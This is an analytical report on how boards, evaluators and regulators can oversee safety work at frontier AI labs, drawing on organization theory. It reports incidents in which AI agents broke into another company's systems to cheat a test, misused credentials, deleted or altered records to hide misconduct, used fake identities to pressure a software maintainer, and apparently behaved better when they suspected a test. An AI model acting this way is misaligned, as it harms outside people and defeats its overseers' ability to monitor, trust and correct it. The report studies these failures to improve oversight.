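Until such evidence exists, an overseer has to judge each clan separately, partly by looking at who leaves. Suppose that 20 of an organization's 100 employees have objected to an important decision on safety grounds. Over the next year, 8 of the 20 leave, but only 8 of the other 80. Objectors have left at four times the rate of their colleagues (40% against 10%). They may have had better offers elsewhere, so the overseer should ask them why they left, preferably through someone who does not report to their former managers. Whatever the reason, the remaining staff will agree with one another more, so a survey of shared values will make the clan look healthier than before.

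Promotions can show whether loyalty has begun to replace competence. Organizations easily make this mistake when nobody can see results, because enthusiasm is visible every day while good judgment may take years to show. The overseer can ask what each recently promoted person got right, who disagreed at the time, and how anyone knows they were right. If the answers are mostly about dedication and fitting in, the organization may be selecting people who identify with its leaders, and they will be poorly placed to notice when the leaders are wrong. Tests with planted faults can also help, since a reviewer who finds only 4 faults out of 20 is performing poorly, however loyal they are.

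The most serious sign of drift is that nobody outside can check the members' judgment. Specialists from another organization can usually follow a technical argument, even if members say that only insiders understand the work. The members may be partly right, since a newcomer to the US Senate also needs years to learn its traditions, and outside specialists may miss some of the history behind an argument. An overseer can give these specialists the documents the insiders reviewed and compare the problems each group finds. Outsiders will sometimes be wrong, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate rather than proof of drift. If the organization refuses to let any qualified outsider see the documents, the overseer has only the members' word that their shared values are producing good work.

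## What can be observed about safety in a frontier AI lab

Safety work at a frontier AI lab includes securing model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring deployed models, responding to incidents, doing alignment research and deciding whether to release a model. A lab can do one of these well and another badly. How much anyone can observe of this work depends on their position. Managers work inside the lab, outside evaluators get whatever access it grants them, and the public mostly reads what it publishes.

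### Six tasks and who can see them

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Managers can check who has access to the weights and whether staff have fixed known security flaws. Evaluators can audit the same things if the lab lets them, but the public gets few details because those details would also help thieves. Theft of weights is harder to detect than most thefts because the original stays in place, so a lab may learn of it only when the copy turns up elsewhere.

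Tests for dangerous capabilities produce scores, which evaluators can check by running the tests again. The outcome that matters is whether the lab learned in time what its model could do. Sometimes the results clearly change a decision. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026, after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold in internal tests. But tests can stop being informative. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about the company's assessment of its own risks, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer show which was more capable.

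Labs monitor deployed models with classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous content, and with logs that staff can search. Managers can count what the classifiers catch but not what they miss. The same blog post describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. A lack of alerts can mean that the traffic was harmless or that no classifier checked it.

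Incident response is the easiest of the six to judge, because both the work and its result are visible soon after someone raises the alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Incident response can be judged this way only when somebody has found the incident.

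Alignment research aims to make models reliably act as their developers intend. Managers can read the papers and inspect the experiments, but they cannot see whether a method will still work on a more capable model. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation nonprofit METR argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game the benchmark.

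Managers make the release decision themselves, so the board oversees them. It can read the test results and ask who disagreed. If the lab releases the model and no harm follows, the decision may have been sound or lucky. If the lab holds the model back, nobody learns what would have happened. The risk also begins before release, because labs use new models internally first. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than checking one model at its public release.

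The table is this report's own application of Ouchi and Wilson, neither of whom wrote about AI labs. The entries in the second and third columns are for managers, evaluators with access, and the public, in that order, except in the last row, where the board replaces managers.

| Task | Can they see the activity? | Can they see the outcome? | Does anyone know what works? | Wilson's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
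| Securing model weights | Yes / partly / hardly | Partly / partly / hardly | Mostly | Procedural |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes / yes / partly | Partly / partly / hardly | Partly | Procedural |
| Monitoring deployed models | Yes / partly / hardly | Partly / partly / hardly | Partly | Procedural |
| Responding to known incidents | Yes / partly / partly | Yes / mostly / partly | Mostly | Production |
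| Alignment research | Partly / partly / partly | No / no / no | Hardly | Coping |
| Deciding to release | Yes / partly / hardly | No / no / no | Hardly | Procedural |

The fourth column addresses Ouchi's question, and its entries are the most open to dispute. The last column describes the task as managers or the board see it. The public can see little of either the work or its results, so most of these tasks look like coping work to them. Labs may therefore face public pressure mainly after a scandal, as Wilson's police chiefs do.

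### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic assessed its own risks and concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, was low. METR's reviewers tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

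This is the attribution problem from the English infection program again. The outcome was good, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes several claims that could each explain low risk, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

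risk = P(model is capable of catastrophe) × P(it attempts one, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it attempts one)

Suppose a capable model would make an attempt with probability 1 in 10. Good safeguards fail 1 time in 100 and poor ones 1 time in 2. A weak model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable enough, and a strong one 1 in 2.

| | Good safeguards | Poor safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
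| **Strong model** | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40 |

These invented figures show why it matters whether risk is low because the model is weak or because the safeguards are good. With the weak model, a lab with poor safeguards will almost certainly have the same clean record as a lab with good ones. If both labs then build the strong model, the lab with poor safeguards faces a 2.5% chance of catastrophe, and its board could not have learned this from the lab's record.

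Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. They criticized the report, which suggests that the possibility of a veto did not make them very timid. The arrangement is still bad for the public, because people would not get to read a review that a lab had blocked.

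### What METR saw that the public could not

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an outsider who had carefully read all the public evidence would therefore have been too optimistic about this safeguard.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent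 with these figures, but readers could not tell from it how close they were to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR's access has since improved. In a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026) says that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But this did not give the public much more to read. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could accelerate other developers,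 which is a reasonable concern if faster progress adds to the danger. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly to the company. People with access to the evidence still have to interpret it. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

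### What the published incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in was part of an attempt to cheat on an internal test, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which carried Reuters' reporting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the reports that OpenAI and two outside research firms published in August, and noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

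In September OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) calls them the first reports of their kind. They involved unreleased models during training and testing. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) lists hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online among the problems. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

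A rising total could mean that OpenAI's models are getting worse, that it is finding more of their failures, or that it has become more willing to publish them:

published cases = failures × share found × share published

Suppose a lab has 40 failures in one quarter, finds half of them and publishes half of those, or 10. In the next quarter it has 20 failures, finds 90% of them and publishes all it finds. The published total rises to 18 although the number of failures has halved. If outsiders punish the lab for the higher total, they give it a reason to look less carefully, much as a manager who rewards low near-miss counts gets fewer reports.

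The number of failures a lab finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, because a search about 3,400 times as large could easily have found many more.

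AI companies partly choose which safety incidents to make public. OpenAI did not disclose that its AI agents had taken over a German wiki until outside researchers exposed the incident. The company explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In October, its chief executive said that none of the incidents it had yet to disclose was as severe as those already public, but outsiders could not check this at the time (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic both later admitted that incidents had gone further than the first reports suggested (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

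Outsiders can find some incidents without a lab's help, but only when AI agents leave traces in public. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, the researchers who exposed the wiki incident, found traces of unauthorized activity on several more websites.

Public databases therefore partly measure disclosure and news coverage. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry on OpenAI's July incidents, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is based on a news article and includes an AI-generated summary. METR has slightly better information, because it assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and companies shared two incidents with it anonymously. But METR cautions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have missed or not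 reported much more severe incidents.

### Harms that can be counted

The growing list of cases suggests that some safety outcomes can be observed. Labs can count attempts at misuse, security breaches and incidents of AI agents misbehaving, and outsiders can count some of these too.

A frontier AI lab can largely observe frequent, small harms. Suppose it reviews a random sample of 10,000 tasks that its AI agents performed last month and finds 20 in which a model exceeded its permissions, a rate of 0.2% (95% confidence interval about 0.12% to 0.31%). The lab changes its training, reviews another 10,000 tasks and finds five, a rate of 0.05% (about 0.02% to 0.12%). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Managers would still need to rule out other causes, such as easier tasks, but they would have a usable result within two months.

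Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, as the calculation for ten quiet years showed. A lab can use small incidents as warnings only if they share causes with the large ones, and some may. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A more capable model with the same tendencies could do much more damage, so reducing those tendencies is worthwhile even if the incidents so far were minor.

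Other routes to catastrophe may produce few small incidents or none. A model that concealed its aims until it could achieve them would have a good record up to that point. A thousand attempts at credit card fraud are also little help in estimating the chance that one person will use a model to make a biological weapon. The ratio of small to large harms is unknown and probably changes as models improve, so a lab that halves its small incidents has not necessarily halved the risk of a catastrophe.

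How close an incident came to disaster may be more informative than how much damage it did. METR grades incidents partly by the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop them. By that standard, an incident that harmed nobody can still be serious if one alert person prevented the harm.

### When a model says it is being tested

UK AISI's incident in July 2026 was of this kind. The institute was testing seven models on cybersecurity tasks, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse off. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of that model's 43 runs were affected, or about 21%. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious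 code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only afterward, because nobody had built live monitoring for the test. The institute could not be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. If the model took the people for characters in an exercise, its behavior might be weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

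Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model's written reasoning often concluded that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This makes it less convincing that the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, although these experiments were also simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model claims that the situation is not real.

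Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

Suppose an older model attacks in 10% of runs and a newer one in 2%, and the newer one mentions being tested in 80% of its runs. Two quite different patterns would produce the same 2%:

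| | Attacks when it mentions a test | Attacks when it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training improved its conduct** | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **It behaves well when it suspects a test** | 0% | 10% | 2% |

An evaluator who reports only the overall rate cannot tell these apart. Separating the runs helps, but a model may detect a test without any mention of it in the transcript, so the middle column may include runs in which the model detected the test. In its own risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

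### When models do most of the work

Automation changes how much of the activity itself managers can see. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is rough because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms of the company that includes the 26% figure.

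An AI agent's work is in one respect easier to observe than a human researcher's, because the agent can leave a record of every command it runs, while the researcher may never tell anyone why they ignored an odd result.

The records may still go unread. If engineers had time to read all of one another's code in 2024 and have the same amount of time now, they can read only about 2% of it. Reuters reported indications that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was watching its AI agents as they went wrong in the summer's incidents, although managers could have seen the activity. OpenAI's investigators later had to work back through months of old logs.

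Labs can use models to review transcripts. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million and Claude reviewed those. No human team could have done that in a few weeks. But a model reviewing the output of similar models may miss the same problems they do, because they were trained in similar ways.

The records may also mislead reviewers. Shepparton News reports that some of OpenAI's models tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring harder, since a reviewer might accept a false claim that the targets were simulated. A lab can prevent tampering by keeping its logs where the models cannot change them, but its reviewers could still accept invalid justifications. It can measure how often they do so by planting transcripts of known misconduct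 among the real ones.

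## Choosing controls for an AI lab

A frontier AI lab needs more than one kind of control because its tasks fall into different cells of Ouchi's and Wilson's tables. Two recent papers apply organization theory to this problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) uses principal–agent theory and research on accountability to examine who can stop a release and who answers for approving one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) starts from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, people who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs can drift in the same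 way, as each release that causes no catastrophe becomes a reason to approve the next.

Neither paper shows that its proposals work in a lab. The rest of the advice below is an inference from research on other kinds of work.

### Rewarding results

There is little public evidence that any frontier AI lab ties pay or promotion to safety. Some may do so privately, since companies rarely publish how they set most employees' pay.

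Microsoft offers a comparison from computer security. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into senior US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that one-third of the individual performance part of each top executive's bonus would depend on that executive's cybersecurity work.

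A committee of Microsoft's board judges this work. This is better than paying a fixed sum for each year without a breach, because avoiding a breach may be luck. The committee also has evidence to consider, such as how quickly staff fixed known flaws. An AI lab could use a similar bonus for protecting model weights or responding to incidents. The bonus would be riskier for alignment research, because nobody knows which results will hold up on more capable models, so researchers would have a reason to produce whatever impressed the committee.

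Revenue and release dates are much easier to measure, but pursuing them works against caution. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. In September their chief executives again urged caution, and OpenAI planned to delay its share sale (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size needs income from its next model, even if its leaders want to slow down.

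Owning shares can give employees a similar reason to hurry. Suppose someone who helps decide on releases owns $2 million in company stock, and delaying a model would lower the share price by 3%, costing them $60,000. Suppose also that releasing it now adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless, an expected loss of $2,000. This person is better off financially if the model is released now unless the added risk exceeds 3%, however much an accident would harm people outside the company.

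To weaken competing rewards, as Holmström and Milgrom suggest, a lab could ignore revenue and release dates when deciding the pay and promotion of people who run safety tests or approve releases. It could also promote people for finding serious problems rather than for keeping incident counts low, and have experienced colleagues judge how serious the problems were.

### Procedures and the laws behind them

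Published safety frameworks are AI labs' most visible control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers of danger. In biology and chemistry, for example, a second-tier model could help a novice create a known threat, and a third-tier model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Before release, staff run tests and use the scores as a proxy for these dangers. OpenAI does not release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. Otherwise, it records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning.

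OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. That is a sensible way to handle an imperfect proxy. But the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by what it calls "a holistic judgment", so two honest reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same scores.

The timing of the checks is another weakness. OpenAI applies this framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal training and testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final model shortly before release could not have caught it.

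Legislators and regulators have begun to require such procedures. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and was due to take effect in January 2027.

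The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. OpenAI uses its framework document for both the California law and the EU code.

Most of the duties in these laws and frameworks concern activity:

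| Duty | Activity or outcome? | Evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Activity | The lab delays a release because the model fails a condition |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Activity, using proxies for an outcome | The lab adds safeguards after a score passes a preset level |
| Hold back a model whose remaining risk is too high | Outcome, but only as the lab estimates it | The lab holds back a model that its sales staff wanted |
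| Report serious incidents | Activity that follows a bad outcome | The lab changes how it works, beyond fixing the one fault |
| Protect staff who report dangers | Activity | The lab acts on a report and its author keeps the job |

OpenAI defines severe harm by outcomes, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But the company's duties are mainly to assess that risk, write about it and act on its own assessment. These are management rules of the kind Coglianese and Lazer studied. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster.

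A record of changed decisions would be better evidence that a control works than a record of compliance. OpenAI provided a good example when it paused development of Astra after the model crossed a threshold in internal tests. A weaker example is METR's (2026) updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, published in May 2026. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along the same lines. This suggests that outside review can accompany changes to what a lab publishes, but it does not show an effect on what the lab builds or releases.

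Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result. They consider the second number more informative than a count of emergency stops, since a lab with few stops may have dealt with problems early. The figures would still need an audit, because a lab could log trivial objections and accept them all.

OpenAI promises to publish important changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can already compare the dates of these changes with model release dates to check whether the company loosened a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it.

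Even a good procedure fails if it takes too long. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months, while a full outside check takes six months and the checkers handle one model at a time. After two years, the lab has built six models and the checkers have checked three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They propose that labs publish how long each model took to build and to check, and decide in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next step.

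### Hiring for the mission

Labs also hire people who already care about safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Ouchi would call such hiring selection, and it should have given the company's early staff much in common. A clan also needs stable membership and little conflict over goals, and both are hard to preserve in a lab that grows quickly and sells shares.

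OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By July 2025 it had more than 3,000, according to Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had left that year. Even if nobody had left, only about one in four of them would have been there 20 months earlier. French-Owen had worked there for about a year, which already put him in the top 30% by length of service. If people need three years to absorb a group's values, as in the earlier example, most of these employees were at most about a third of the way through.

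The conflict over goals has become more visible at Anthropic. Nolan describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the company has tried to protect its mission by letting the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and an independent trust appoint most of the directors. This makes it harder for outside investors to force a release, but the founders and staff also own shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after the company missed a revenue target.

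Employees' shares favor safety in one way: once staff can sell them, some will have enough money to object or resign without worrying about rent. Ouchi's doubts about training people into new values were strongest for employees who cannot easily leave. A lab's senior researchers can leave much more easily, though a new employee on a work visa may not be able to.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 shows how hard it is to tell from outside what a workforce values. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, investors also applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees may have believed that Altman was best for the mission, felt loyal to him personally, or wanted to protect a share sale that was about to make many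 of them rich. Signing the letter was consistent with any of these motives, and a board that hoped to rely on shared values would have needed to know which ones applied.

Some people at labs disagree in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. It is a good sign that Hubinger could say this and stay at the company, but one senior researcher's freedom is little evidence of what a new employee would risk.

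A lab cannot create a culture in which people speak up just by ordering it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a tool with predictable effects. It describes culture as a frame that can permit a junior operator to override a senior one when safety requires it. The junior operator still has to notice the problem and be given a way to act on it.

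### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

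The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI models, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly about safety.

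Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy said.

The effect on their former colleagues depends more on whether those colleagues can tell what was not allowed than on who was right. If they can't, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI also said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". In a clan, trust can mean confidence that a colleague will pursue the shared goal, or that a colleague will not embarrass the group. A lab that wants the first kind of trust could give staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators, and let someone outside the management chain decide whether a disclosure went beyond it.

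### Protecting people who speak up

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, already promised protection from retaliation to anyone who raised concerns in good faith. Staff can also use an anonymous phone line, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, or go to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. In an undated comparison, AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier lab. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

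California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. But METR is a nonprofit, not a government agency, so a conversation with its staff may not be protected. The dispute over Korbak's dismissal suggests that this gap could matter.

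Whistleblowing works best against concealment. An employee who knows that managers deleted a failed test can report it, and an investigator can look for the file. It helps much less when nobody knows whether a safeguard works. A researcher with a strong hunch that a model behaves deceptively has no violation to report, and needs another way to influence the decision to release it.

### Evaluators, auditors and supervisors

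An outside evaluator might hear about such a hunch if the lab lets the evaluator talk to the person who has it. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces the work the company began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each group studies a different question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.

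Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one agreement in unusual detail:

- **Access:** for six weeks, its staff can examine a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more.
- **Money:** Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and office space.
- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve each person.
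- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Disagreements:** Transluce can go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation, which also receives the full report.

Transluce itself calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. Its right to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused is valuable because readers can see where the evaluators could not look. The rule on internal models is more troubling, because several of the year's incidents involved unreleased models and the public would not learn what Transluce found about those models.

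In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale research group, noted that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

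Apollo's team also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the program but argues that it does not meet the promise. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects the company from rumors, but an employee with an unpopular concern may not want management to hear about it through a request for confirmation.

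Anthropic gives METR broader access, and also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. An evaluator can also lose its independence if it hopes the company will buy it, because that gives it a reason to be agreeable. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

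None of these evaluators can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them with bank supervisors, who do not depend on a bank's goodwill for their pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They propose paying lab supervisors from a shared fund and publishing a list of things a supervisor could halt, such as a training run above a certain size. The table compares such a supervisor with three other outside checks.

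| Outside check | What it can examine | What it can do when it disagrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Whatever the lab agrees to show | Publish, subject to redactions, or go to the board | The lab can ignore the findings |
| Auditor | Records of whether the lab followed its framework | Refuse to approve the lab's account | The framework itself may not work |
| Supervisor with power to stop | Whatever the contract or law allows | Halt a listed activity | It may hesitate to use the power |
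| Profession | Its own members' conduct | Expel a member | It has no proven methods to enforce |

The power to stop a release is useful only if somebody is prepared to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after Switzerland's supervisor had voiced concerns for years without using its strongest powers. A supervisor of AI labs would be in a harder position, because a bank's losses eventually show up in its accounts, whereas a supervisor that stopped a release could not later prove that it had prevented anything.

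AI safety does not yet have a profession with its own sanctions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a practice that such a profession could adopt, in which an independent group examines every major safety claim on the assumption that it is wrong. Licensing people for their technical methods would be premature while nobody knows which methods work, but a professional body could start by enforcing honesty. It could expel members who hide a failed test or misstate a result, since people can recognize this misconduct without knowing how to align a model. A researcher under pressure from an employer could then appeal to outside rules, as a doctor can.

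### Procedure first or shared values first?

The argument for starting with procedure is that a board with limited time can check what thousands of employees did much more easily than what they believe. A written rule remains when staff leave, and it can protect a newcomer whom nobody trusts yet. It can also bind a founder who has come to think that the company's success and the world's safety are the same thing. Other labs can copy it, and a legislature can require it. When a procedure fails, it often leaves evidence, such as a missing signature or a test that nobody ran.

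Those who would start with shared values can reply that procedures cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Models change faster than committees revise their rules, and the last step in OpenAI's own framework is a judgment that cannot be reduced to a rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A checklist written before May would probably not have helped them understand what they were seeing. It might have helped to have a few people who cared enough to keep asking what the traffic was, and colleagues who welcomed the question.

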